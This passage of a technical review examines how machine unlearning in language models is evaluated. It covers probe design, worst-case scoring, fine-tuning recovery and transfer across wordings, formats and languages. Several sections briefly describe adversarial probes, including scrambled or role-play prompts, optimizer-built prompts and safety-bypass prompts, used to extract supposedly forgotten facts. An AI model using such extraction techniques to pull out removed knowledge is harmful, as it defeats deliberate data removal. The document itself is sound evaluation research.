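Worst-case scores also depend on the number of probes. If each probe independently has a 1% chance of extracting a fact, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with 15 probes and 60% with 90. Singh and colleagues used nine paraphrases per question on RWKU and 15 on their own benchmark, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. A worst-case rate of 10% on a large probe set may reflect better forgetting than 5% on a small one.

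Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in one reply out of a thousand, testing each fact with 90 replies will make about 9% of forgotten facts appear to be remembered. The problem is much worse for yes-or-no questions, and TOFU has many of them, such as whether an author's books are available in other languages. A model that guesses at random on each of 15 wordings has only a 1 in 32,768 chance of getting them all wrong.

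Singh and colleagues report the average for retain questions because what matters there is how often the model still answers correctly. A ten-point drop in the forget rate is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point drop in retain accuracy.

### Choosing facts and checking that the model knows them

SUITE is the most detailed example of how to build such a test. For each topic, Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro draft 25 facts, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Five of the facts identify the event through details such as its date and mission code, and the other 20 are more specific.

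Each fact has to lead to a question with one short answer. "Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff because a seal failed" is unsuitable because it contains two facts, and a model might forget only one of them. A question about the timing has to ask for seconds, to avoid confusion over answers in minutes, and the expected answer is the familiar "73", not a more precise figure from the telemetry. If a question describes the event without naming it, the description has to fit only that event. "The shuttle that carried seven crew members" is too broad because Columbia also carried seven.

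The next step is to check that the original model can answer the questions. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B gave 23 of the 25 Challenger facts in response to direct questions and all 25 in response to reversed ones. For Steve Jobs's medical history, it gave only 13 of the 25 facts in response to direct and indirect questions combined, and 19 in response to reversed ones. If it gives none of the Jobs facts in response to direct or indirect questions after unlearning, the developer has evidence of forgetting for only those 13 facts.

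A yes-or-no check is also a poor measure of how firmly the model knew a fact. On Singh and colleagues' benchmark, the original model gave the correct answers an average log-probability of −1.78 per token (a typical token probability of about 17%), compared with −0.52 (about 59%) for questions about four celebrities from RWKU. Facts that the model barely preferred before unlearning may be easier to suppress.

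### Writing the forget probes

SUITE tests for the 73 seconds with the direct, reversed and indirect questions described earlier. It uses 15 test versions of each, written by a different model from the one that wrote the training versions. Training includes no indirect questions. Holding out a whole type of question matters because a model that has learned only to recognize direct questions can still do well on unseen paraphrases.

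A model that has forgotten the 73 seconds can still answer the reversed question correctly, because Columbia broke up on re-entry and Challenger was the only other shuttle lost in flight. This may partly explain why the original model did better on reversed questions than on direct ones. One possible control is to ask the question with a false time, such as which shuttle broke apart 41 seconds after liftoff. If the model still answers "Challenger", its answer to the true version is poor evidence that it knows the timing.

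As in the earlier benchmark, Peleg and colleagues also ask each question after three retain questions from the same topic. In total, they test each fact with at least 90 prompts. The added context is partly familiar to the models, though, because each training example also came after up to two unrelated questions and answers.

SUITE also has ten hostile variants of each direct question. Some scramble the words or replace letters with digits, and others add a distracting introduction, assign the model a role or turn the question into a riddle. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics from Llama at once, these variants raised JensUn's worst-case rate from 8% to 13% and NPO's from 35% to 38%.

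Those increases are small, but the hostile questions were also a fairly weak test. They brought out 64% of the facts from the original model, while ordinary direct questions brought out 71%. A strange prompt can stop a model from answering even if the model still contains the fact. A developer should therefore check how many facts each new kind of probe brings out of the original model.

### Grading the retain probes

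Peleg and colleagues arrange retain topics in 16 tiers around the target to find where forgetting stops. Tier 0 covers the rest of Challenger's history, tier 1 the Columbia disaster, and tier 2 the Apollo 1 fire. Later tiers include the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapse (tier 10) and the International Space Station (tier 15). The first 11 tiers have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing. The last five have 25 each, all used to test whether protection extends to topics left out of training.

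The tiers are only a rough guide to distance, because their order is debatable. For example, the first Moon landing is in tier 14, further from Challenger than the Hindenburg airship (tier 8) or the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (tier 11). Peleg and colleagues used a language model to help order the tiers, with human corrections, and suggest that a developer could instead use the model that is about to undergo unlearning.

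The tiers also differ in difficulty. The original Llama correctly answered 33.2% of test questions in tiers 1 to 10 and 64.8% in the more distant tiers 11 to 15. A developer who looked only at accuracy after unlearning could mistake this difference for damage that fades with distance, so the fair measure is the change in accuracy from before to after unlearning within each tier.

The test also includes the same-syntax and same-word questions from the previous section, which detect false triggers.

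### Deciding whether an answer reveals the fact

SUITE uses another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, to check the replies for leaks. Peleg and colleagues instruct it to look for information that the question doesn't already contain and that someone couldn't easily guess. For the Challenger question, "about 73 seconds" counts as a leak, but "a few seconds" doesn't. A refusal followed by the answer also counts, and so does the right answer given among several wrong ones.

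These rules are sensible for a strict test, but one example conflicts with the instructions for writing questions. Peleg and colleagues told the question writer not to ask which of the two boosters failed, because a model has an even chance of guessing correctly. Yet they told the judge to count the answer "the right one" as a leak and described it as impossible to guess. Under worst-case scoring, a lucky guess on such a question could make a forgotten fact look as if it had survived.

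The test can also miss leaks, because it cuts replies off after 50 tokens. That is usually enough for such short answers, but not when the fact comes after a long introduction.

SUITE reports nonsense replies separately, so a developer can tell a clear refusal from a breakdown. In a study with 14 participants, the judge and the human readers disagreed about whether a reply was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases. The judge was less reliable on general quality. When Peleg and colleagues swapped the order of two replies, its verdicts were inconsistent in 55.3% of cases, excluding those that were ties both times. They therefore count a win only if the judge prefers the same reply in both orders.

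The developer should report the worst case for each type of question as well as overall, because a single total can't show whether a fact came out through a paraphrase or only through a reversed question. With only 25 facts, finding no leaks would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of up to about 11% among similar facts, assuming the 25 were a random sample of them.

### What the added questions revealed

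The results after training on the narrow Challenger set show how much the choice of probes matters. Each figure is the percentage of the 25 facts that at least one question of the given type brought out.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 |
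| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Judged by direct questions alone, RMU appears to have removed all but one fact and to have outperformed both PDU and NPO. Indirect questions recovered another 19 facts, and reversed questions recovered all 25. RMU's accuracy on the retain questions used in training fell only from 27.7% to 26.1%, so a developer who asked only direct questions would have had little reason for concern.

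The result on indirect questions is more convincing than the one on reversed questions, because a model can answer some of those by elimination. Neither type of question contains the name "Challenger", which triggers RMU's suppression.

Raising the learning rate didn't solve the problem. On the broad set, Peleg and colleagues also tried RMU with ten times the learning rate they eventually chose. The model still revealed 76% of the facts, although its retain accuracy had fallen from 51.1% to 18.8% and its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

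### Fine-tuning as a test

Asking a model questions only shows how it answers in its current state. To test whether the information remained in unlearned models, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the forgotten topics and repeated the worst-case test.

| Method | Facts revealed after unlearning | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% |
| KL refusal loss | 1% | 40% |
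| RMU | 12% | 14% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% |

The unrelated data couldn't have taught the models these dates and names, so GradDiff and the KL loss must have left much of the information in place. Before fine-tuning, both looked better than RMU. But the test behind RMU's result used only paraphrases of direct questions, and SUITE later showed how much such a test can miss. Fine-tuning a model first doesn't help detect remaining knowledge if the questions asked afterward don't cover it.

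Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned the JensUn model on the forgotten facts about two topics, then tested it on the other three. The model revealed 5% of the facts about those three topics after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 15% after 1,000. Testing on different topics matters because recovering the facts used in fine-tuning would show only that the model can learn them again. Earlier research had found that rounding a model's parameters to 8 or 4 bits could restore forgotten knowledge, but doing so restored none in the JensUn model.

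Successful recovery is strong evidence that information remained. Failure is weaker evidence that it is gone, since another fine-tuning set might have worked.

### Deriving a test from the forget set

SUITE relies on people and language models to think of questions. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automatic alternative for requests that cover more than exact texts, such as removing hazardous knowledge or a novel. It aims to test the measures of forgetting themselves. A measure that shows success on the forget set should also show success on other text that the model could have learned from that set.

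The procedure first fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set. The original model then continues a sentence from the set, and the procedure repeatedly changes and rephrases the result. One step searches for words that move the sentence away from the forget set in the model's internal representation. Another favours wording to which the fine-tuned copy assigns a higher probability.

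A sentence enters the test only if it passes three checks:

- Fine-tuning on the forget set made it more probable, by at least as much as it did for the bottom quarter of forget-set sentences.
- It is at least 1.5 times as far from its 100 nearest forget-set sentences as a typical forget-set sentence is from its own neighbours.
- The original model finds it reasonably probable, which excludes gibberish.

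Jia and colleagues produced 100 such sentences for each combination of three models and three forget sets: a recent fantasy novel, toxic comments, and biological texts related to weapons. They unlearned each forget set with NPO and RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models, and applied seven measures to the original and derived texts. They called a measure inconsistent if its averages on the two types of text differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 61.1% of cases.

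The measures behaved quite differently. The table counts the results across the 18 models.

| Measure | Derived text looks less forgotten | No clear difference | Derived text looks more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization: how much of the text an optimized prompt can bring out | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Likelihood of the text | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Min-K%: probability of the least likely tokens | 11 | 7 | 0 |
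| Min-K%++: a normalized version of Min-K% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Orthogonalization: likelihood after partly reversing the unlearning | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Logit lens: likelihood read from an earlier layer | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| zlib ratio: likelihood adjusted for how well the text compresses | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The memorization measure was the least consistent, and the logit lens was the most consistent. The zlib ratio often differed in the opposite direction, suggesting that the model had forgotten the derived text more thoroughly than the forget set. The 77 inconsistent results therefore include 68 that suggest hidden knowledge and nine that suggest the reverse. Consistency also varied by forget set, with inconsistent results in 38 of 42 cases for the novel, 22 for the biological texts and 17 for the toxic comments.

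These results show that a score on the forget set may not apply to related text, but they don't establish how much knowledge survived. The derived sentences come from the original model and have to be fairly probable under it, so they may have had higher likelihoods than the forget set even before unlearning. The main comparison uses only the unlearned models, so it doesn't account for this possible difference. Scores from the original model, or from one that had never seen the forget set, would help separate the difference from surviving knowledge.

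It is also unclear how closely the derived text relates to the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel could make a sentence more probable because it shares the novel's style, even if it has nothing to do with the plot. In one check, Jia and colleagues compared the novel with the other novels in the experiment, and 90% of the derived sentences fell into topic groups dominated by that novel. But when they used a language model to group the novel's own sentences by topic, 63% of the derived sentences fitted none of the groups.

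The large differences for the novel are harder to attribute to a failure of the measures. To create a model that knew the novel, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned on both the novel and fan fiction based on it, then unlearned only the novel. The model had therefore learned some of the same characters and events from text that nobody tried to remove, which may be realistic for a published book.

When Jia and colleagues lowered the distance requirement from 1.5 times the typical distance to the typical distance itself, the differences shrank, and some nearly disappeared. They present the method as a way to find faults in a measure, and a measure that passes could still fail on other text. For a specific fact such as the 73 seconds, questions with known answers are easier to interpret, because a correct reply shows directly that the model can still give the fact.

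## Whether forgetting carries over to new wordings and question formats

Forgetting carries over much better to new wordings than to new question formats, though some of the best-known results exaggerate how often it fails to carry over to either. A reworded question, such as "How long into its flight did Challenger come apart?", still requires the unlearned model to produce "73 seconds". A multiple-choice version requires it to recognize the right time in a list and answer with a letter.

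### Early evidence of leaks

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, re-examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. On familiarity, the original measure, the model scored 77% lower than Llama-2. But a model scores higher on familiarity when it continues passages with names and details from the books, and the unlearning had trained this model to write generic substitutes instead. Lynch and colleagues therefore tested both models on trivia questions written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and most of the gap between the two disappeared when they had to choose between two answers.

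Changing the prompt while keeping the familiarity measure had less effect. Opening lines from the first book and prompts designed to get around safety training each raised the unlearned model's score modestly, but it stayed below the original model's. On the easier two-choice questions, a linear classifier predicted the right answer from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's. The unlearned model had evidently kept much of its knowledge of the books but become less likely to write about them.

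Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extended this criticism to the benchmarks. They allowed only questions an ordinary user might ask, in the benchmark's language and on its subject, with no scrambled characters or prompts found by an optimizer. Even so, simple changes to popular benchmarks brought out supposedly unlearned information, or revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than the original tests had. They attributed part of the problem to benchmarks that encourage researchers to fit their methods to the test questions. Some benchmarks for removing a general concept supply no separate training data, so only the test questions define what the model should forget.

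Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. Nearly half used one of five popular forget sets, which gives those sets a lot of influence. All language models are sensitive to how people phrase questions, but Thaker and colleagues point out that this matters more after unlearning, because an answer that reappears can be a breach of privacy, not just noise in a benchmark score. They also report that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to rewording than it was before. Testing that claim requires the original model's answers to the same reworded questions, which many later studies don't report.

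### Reworded questions

Wang and colleagues built the UGBench benchmark to test whether unlearning generalizes. It covers 13 variants of seven unlearning methods and includes reworded questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and about Harry Potter. They conclude that existing methods consistently fail to generalize. As evidence, they report that on reworded Harry Potter questions, even the most effective existing method left the probability of the right answer 43.5 points higher than in a model fine-tuned without those questions.

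The gap on the original questions was slightly larger, at 45.6 points. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the forget questions | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Instructed to act as if it had forgotten, with no unlearning | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.7% | 66.1% |
| NPO | 65.1% | 63.1% |
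| Assistant-model method | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| PERMU | 55.2% | 54.3% |

Wang and colleagues don't report the model's scores before unlearning, but the instructed model is a reasonable stand-in because its parameters were unchanged and it still answered the original questions perfectly. Compared with that model, gradient ascent lowered the answer's probability by 31.0 points on the original questions and 28.7 on the reworded ones, so about 93% of the drop carried over. For NPO, the figure was 92%. But there was little forgetting to carry over. After gradient ascent, the model's replies still contained about 93% of the reference answers' words in both versions of the test.

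The TOFU results are harder to use because the instruction changed many of the instructed model's replies, so it is no longer a good stand-in. Rewording also lowers scores regardless of unlearning. After the assistant-model method, which had hardly affected the ten authors in question, ROUGE was 94.5 on the original questions and 49.7 on the reworded ones. The model had learned these authors from one set of question-answer pairs and probably no longer reproduced the reference sentences when the questions changed. A developer who looked only at scores after unlearning could mistake this drop for forgetting that generalizes unusually well.

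Refusals carried over to reworded TOFU questions. DPO with a retain term reduced ROUGE to 36.6 on the original questions and 27.8 on the reworded ones, both below the scores of a model that had never seen the authors. But it didn't make the correct answers much less likely. The unlearned model still gave them a probability of 87.1% on the original questions and 65.4% on the reworded ones, compared with about 15% and 12% for the model that had never seen the authors.

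Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for poor generalization. One is that unlearned models can still produce reworded answers. In their test, rewording the question too raised the probability of a reworded answer by at most 1.4 percentage points. For gradient ascent, that probability was only 9.5% on the original questions and 10.8% on the reworded ones. These figures are weak evidence of surviving knowledge, given how much probability a model that never saw the authors assigns to ordinary phrasing.

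Their other explanation is that target facts re-emerge in the middle layers. In models unlearned with gradient ascent, the first important word of the right answer rises rapidly in the ranking of possible next words across these layers, and it usually still ranks high in the final layers. This shows that the model retains the fact, but it doesn't explain why forgetting would carry over to one wording and not another.

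Wang and colleagues came closer to a fair test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They fine-tuned it on general facts and then applied eight unlearning methods. For every method, scores on the original and reworded questions differed by less than five points on both ROUGE and answer probability. With NPO, for instance, ROUGE was 57.5 on the original questions and 58.9 on the reworded ones.

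Individual facts can still leak even when the averages are similar. Wang and colleagues asked a model unlearned with the assistant-model method which genre the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was best known for, and it answered travelogues. When they asked "For which genre of literature" he was best recognized, it answered French literature, which it was supposed to have forgotten. New wordings also brought out a few of the facts in the narrow Challenger set after unlearning with NPO.

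*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* did not find such similar averages. Studies may disagree because some trained their models harder than others. A model that has barely changed will score about the same on both versions of the questions, while a method that trains very hard on a narrow set of questions has more opportunity to suppress their particular wording.

### Four formats in the ORT benchmark

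The clearest evidence on question format comes from ORT, a benchmark that *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* introduced. It tests facts about 200 real people with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions whose answers the model must spell out character by character. The researchers applied gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and DPO to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell compared with the original model. The table gives the results for two methods on Llama.

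| Format | Refusal training | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 58% | 42% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 34% | 49% |
| Multiple choice | 6% | 20% |
| Answer spelled out by character | 19% | 15% |

The researchers call this pattern form-dependent bias and attribute it to two failures. The first is poor transfer between tasks. Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions, so its effect shrinks from 58% to 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences, which aren't questions. The second is poor transfer to answer tokens that weren't in the forget set, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or the separate characters of a spelled-out name.

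The explanation based on tokens fits the gradient ascent results well, since gradient ascent's two smallest effects are on the two formats with unfamiliar answers. It fits refusal training less well, because refusal training had three times as much effect on spelled-out answers as on multiple choice, though neither format uses the original answer tokens. A request to spell out someone's birthplace is still an open question that the model can decline, but the model may never have learned to refuse when it is given a list of options and expected to answer with a letter.

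### How much of the difference is due to format

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable across question formats, because guessing helps much more with four listed options than with filling in a blank. A relative drop of nearly 100% is therefore possible on fill-in-the-blank items but not on multiple choice.

Let $p_0$ be the probability of the right answer before unlearning, $p_1$ the probability afterwards, and $c$ the probability that a model without the fact would give it. The share of the knowledge-based advantage that unlearning removed is

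$$L = \frac{p_0-p_1}{p_0-c}.$$

In ORT's multiple-choice test, $p_0$ was about 0.71 for Llama. Gradient ascent cut this by 20%, or 0.142. With $c = 0.25$,

$$L = \frac{0.142}{0.71-0.25} \approx 31\%.$$

That is still less than the 49% on fill-in-the-blank items, but the correction narrows the gap from 29 points to 18. It raises refusal training's effect on multiple choice only from 6% to about 9%, so chance can't explain why refusal training fails on that format.

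Even 25% may be too low a value for $c$. A model that knows nothing about a novelist may still rule out a birth year in the wrong century. If a model without the fact could reach 40% by such elimination, gradient ascent would have removed 46% of the advantage, nearly as much as on fill-in-the-blank items. ORT uses real people from the pretraining data, so there is no model without these facts on which to measure $c$. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether multiple-choice questions draw out more of the knowledge that remains after gradient ascent or are only easier to guess.

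When a model spells out a name, the later characters can keep a high probability even if the model has forgotten the name, which may make forgetting look weaker than it is. For example, once the model has written "S-t-e-p-h-e", it needs no knowledge of the person to add "n".

Damage to other facts makes the formats even harder to compare. If a method lowers the probability of retained answers in one format almost as much as it lowers that of target answers, the model has mostly become worse at that format. A rough correction is to measure how much further the target answers fell than the retained ones. If target answers keep 42% of their original probability and retained answers keep 52%, the additional loss is $1 - 0.42/0.52$, or about 19%. The table applies this calculation to the ORT results.

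| Model and method | Format | Loss on target facts | Loss on retained facts | Additional loss on target facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal training | Plain question | 58.1% | 48.1% | 19% |
| Llama, NPO | Fill-in-the-blank | 53.4% | 21.3% | 41% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | Multiple choice | 20.0% | 8.4% | 13% |
| Llama, refusal training | Spelled out | 19.2% | 13.9% | 6% |
| Mistral, NPO | Fill-in-the-blank | 55.2% | 31.6% | 35% |
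| Mistral, NPO | Spelled out | 79.5% | 71.6% | 28% |

The calculation ignores the chance floor, so it understates the multiple-choice result. But it considerably changes the interpretation of two other results. Refusal training's large effect on plain questions was mostly a general reluctance to answer plain questions, including ones about people the model was supposed to remember. That reluctance didn't carry over to other formats, and there was no reason to expect it to. On Mistral, most of NPO's large effect on spelled-out answers was also general damage.

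### Multiple choice compared with written answers

Many safety evaluations use only multiple-choice questions. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice results with written answers for 12 unlearning methods. Each method was applied to Llama-3 8B Instruct to remove the biological knowledge in WMDP. In the multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option it scores highest. For written answers, an entailment score measures whether the reply still supports the original model's answer. A few examples in the prompt showed the model the expected style.

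RMU and NPO could reach the same multiple-choice accuracy and still differ greatly on written answers. In one example, models unlearned with the two methods both chose option D where the original model had chosen another, which would count as successful forgetting. When Fan and colleagues let them write freely, both produced nonsense, a failure the multiple-choice result did not show.

The same thing happened with retained abilities. NPO and RMU had similar scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, but NPO did much worse at following instructions and solving written arithmetic problems. Fan and colleagues describe this as over-forgetting, and trace it to a collapse in the scores the NPO-trained model gives to possible next words. The entailment score can't distinguish such a collapse from the loss of a fact, since nonsense doesn't support any answer.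 NPO and related methods generally did best on both tests of forgetting, but part of their success with written answers must come from incoherent text.

Refusal methods looked much weaker than other methods on multiple choice, and Fan and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons they are unpopular. On written answers their results varied widely, and DPO did best among them. The scoring rule probably explains much of their weakness on multiple choice, because picking the highest-scoring option forces an answer from a model that might have replied "I don't know". If ORT compares the options in a similar way, this would also help explain refusal training's 6%.

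Whether the forced answer is a fair test depends on the purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to stop discussing someone should let the model refuse during testing, since it will be able to refuse when people use it. A developer who plans to release the parameters should give the forced answer more weight, because anyone who has the model can read its score for each option. If a model trained to refuse still scores the right option highest, that developer should conclude that it has kept the information.

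Fan and colleagues also tried prompts that an optimizer had designed to extract forgotten answers. NPO and its relatives resisted these prompts better than RMU did, perhaps because they damage the model's writing and so make it harder for the model to reveal anything. Methods that train some form of refusal ranged from almost no resistance to almost complete resistance. Resistance to these prompts was more closely related to resistance to fine-tuning on part of the forget set than to resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A model can therefore pass tests in ordinary wording and still reveal forgotten answers after optimized prompts or fine-tuning.

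### Which transfers to rely on

Forgetting carries over most reliably to ordinary paraphrases. When unlearning makes a model less likely to answer a question correctly, it usually has a similar effect, on average, on rewordings of that question. Developers can't rely on this for any one fact, because exceptions are common enough that someone who keeps asking can find them.

Forgetting also transfers fairly well from prose to fill-in-the-blank sentences for gradient ascent and NPO, and this transfer remains after allowing for damage to other facts. In both formats, the model has to continue a statement with the same words. Forgetting transfers much less reliably from questions to statements. Krishnan and colleagues' refusal-trained models answered "I don't know" to questions about invented people but still completed those people's biographies almost perfectly.

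Forgetting carries over least to questions that test recognition. The evidence includes the ORT results and a study by Krishnan and colleagues, who suppressed frequent facts in OLMo-7B and found that the model still recognized them in true-or-false questions far more often than guessing could explain. Evidence on spelled-out answers is too inconsistent to support a general claim, because the effect was small on Llama and mostly indiscriminate on Mistral.

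### Separating format from knowledge

None of these experiments fully separates a fact from the format in which a model expresses it. A better experiment would teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, but would present each fact as prose, questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple choice until the model could answer in every format. A second model would learn the same formats from other facts, without training on the target facts. Its scores on the target facts would give $c$ for each format, including any correct answers a model can reach by elimination or by completing a half-spelled name.

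The researchers would then unlearn half of the target facts using only plain questions and the other half using only multiple choice, in separate copies of the model, and test every fact in both formats. Facts unlearned through plain questions may survive in multiple choice simply because multiple choice is easier. If the model can also still answer plain questions about facts unlearned through multiple choice, difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

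Multiple choice also changes both the task and the answer tokens, which ORT's explanation treats as separate failures. Researchers could separate the two by asking for Challenger's timing in three ways: as an open question with the answer "73", as a list of options from which the model must copy "73", and as the same list with the answer "C". If the model answered correctly more often when copying an option than when answering the open question, by more than guessing would add, that would suggest the change in task was responsible. A further rise when the model answers with a letter would suggest that the change in tokens also contributed.

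Finally, they could fine-tune the unlearned model on plain questions about unrelated facts. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the unlearning used only plain questions.

| Test after unlearning | The model lost the fact | The model lost a way of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts, plain questions | Falls to $c$ | Falls |
| Target facts, multiple choice | Falls to $c$ | Changes little |
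| Retained facts, plain questions | Changes little | Often falls too |
| Target facts, plain questions, after unrelated fine-tuning | Stays near $c$ | Recovers |

Refusal training on Llama matches the right-hand column in the first three rows, with losses of 58%, 6% and 48%. Gradient ascent falls between the columns. Where it falls depends largely on how well a model that had never read about these people would score on the same multiple-choice questions.

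## Whether forgetting carries over to other languages

Unlearning a fact in one language often makes it harder to extract in others, but seldom as much as in the language used for unlearning. In an early example, Eldan and Russinovich's model revealed Harry Potter facts when questioned in Russian. Several groups have since measured the effect, mostly with invented facts, and their results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer. Much of that variation comes from how they taught the facts and scored the answers.

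### The first findings

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, unlearned English sentences from the multilingual model BLOOM. The model could still predict translations of those sentences about as well as before. They measured the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text, which is a poor measure of memory in this case. Before unlearning, the larger BLOOM model got 35.8% of tokens right on the English sentences to be forgotten and 36.6% on other English sentences. It had apparently not memorized the forget set in particular, so there was little specific knowledge whose loss could have carried over to other languages.

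They then drew each training example at random from all the test languages. To protect other knowledge they used

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}},$$

where the first term keeps predictions close to the original model's, the second is ordinary training on the retain text, and $\kappa$ is the original model's confidence in that text. The model therefore imitates its old self in languages it knew well and learns from the text itself in the others. On 32 real facts in nine languages, BLOOM's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 19.8% in English and from 24.4% to 6.3% in five other well-resourced languages, meaning languages with plenty of training text. Accuracy on other English facts stayed at about 47%. Every language in the test was also in the forget set, so the result shows that covering a language works, not that forgetting reaches languages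 left out.

In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) fine-tuned nine copies of Llama 3 8B, each on true English news articles about 100 stories mixed with false versions in one of nine languages. The false details spread to other languages, though unevenly. Those taught in Hausa appeared in 82 replies to questions in Hausa, but in at most 11 replies to questions in any other language.

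They then used GradDiff, with newly written false articles to forget and true ones to retain. The table shows how the number of false replies changed when the false news had come from a language other than English.

| Language of the forget articles | Questions in English | Questions in the source language | Other well-resourced languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
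| Source language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | Not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half source | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

When the false news had come from English, unlearning in English removed 94% of false replies in every language. A developer who tested only in English would have seen about the same success in both cases.

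Some of the effect of unlearning in the source language is probably general damage to the model's ability in that language. In a repeat with the instruction-tuned model, unlearning in the source language cut accuracy on maths and science problems from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa. Unlearning with the combined set barely reduced accuracy. Lu and Koehn translated only the forget articles, so a model could satisfy both parts of the training loss by getting worse at Hausa and staying good at English. In the combined set, half the false articles are in English too, so getting worse at one language no longer separates the false articles from the true ones.

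### When there is little to lose

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language in which the model learned the facts, the language of the forget set and the language of the questions. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught Qwen2.5-7B about all 200 fictional authors in one language, then used DPO to train it to refuse questions about two of them. A multilingual model scored each reply from 0 to 100 by whether the reply and the reference answer implied each other.

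The table shows how many points the model's score fell on questions in the language in which it had learned the facts. A negative number means the score rose.

| Facts taught in | Score before | Unlearned in English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 86 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 29 | 95 | 16 | 17 |
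| Russian | 95 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 90 | 6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | 77 |

Each figure is an average over five choices of authors, and the smaller figures are imprecise. The 16-point fall in English after unlearning in Turkish, for instance, has a margin of error of 13 points.

Results are much harder to interpret when the questions are in a language in which the model was not taught the facts. The model taught in English scored only 14 on Chinese questions before any unlearning. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 4 points, compared with 90 points on English questions. With a margin of error of 5 points, the drop in Chinese is compatible with no transfer or with the loss of nearly two thirds of the original score. Low starting scores affect most of these results, including the comparison that Xiang and colleagues use to argue that English unlearning reaches Russian better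 than Chinese (a drop of 9 points from a score of 15, against 4 from 14).

A model with a low starting score may still know the fact. When Xiang and colleagues told the English-taught model to reply in English, its score rose by 29 points on Chinese questions and by 61 points on German ones, from a starting score of 11 in German. The model evidently understood the questions and knew the facts, but often couldn't state them in the language of the question. A test that accepts only Chinese answers may therefore miss a fact the model knows, both before and after unlearning.

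The remedy is to teach the model the facts in every language before unlearning. The next table shows the points lost by a Qwen model that had learned about all the authors in all five languages.

| Unlearned in | English questions | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before unlearning | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| English | 88 | 45 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
| German | 39 | 84 | 28 | 21 | 8 |
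| Turkish | 32 | 30 | 87 | 11 | 5 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 11 | 85 | 7 |
| Chinese | 11 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 90 |

Without the floor, transfer from English to Chinese is still only 8 points out of 100, so the floor wasn't masking a large effect there. General damage to the model can't explain the larger drops, because scores on the retained authors fell by no more than 5 points. A single run on Gemma2-9B gave a similar pattern with a wider spread. English unlearning lowered that model's scores by 76 points in Turkish, 70 in German, 39 in Russian and 11 in Chinese.

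Teaching a fact in all five languages could itself change the result, since the model might learn a separate way to recall it in each one. This made little difference when the unlearning was in English. Turkish answers lost 55 points when the facts had been taught only in Turkish and 49 when they had been taught in all five languages. It made more difference when the unlearning was in German. English answers lost 17 points in the model taught only in English and 39 in the model taught in all five languages.

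In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught TOFU to Aya-Expanse 8B in ten languages from five families. They then unlearned two of the dataset's fictional authors in one language at a time and measured the probability of the correct answers as a fraction of its value before unlearning. They conclude that forgetting stays mostly in the unlearned language with all three methods they tested (GradDiff, GradDiff with an added KL term, and NPO). Correlations between the three methods' results ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. If these include cases where the model was unlearned and tested in the same language, as seems likely, they overstate how well the methods agree on transfer.

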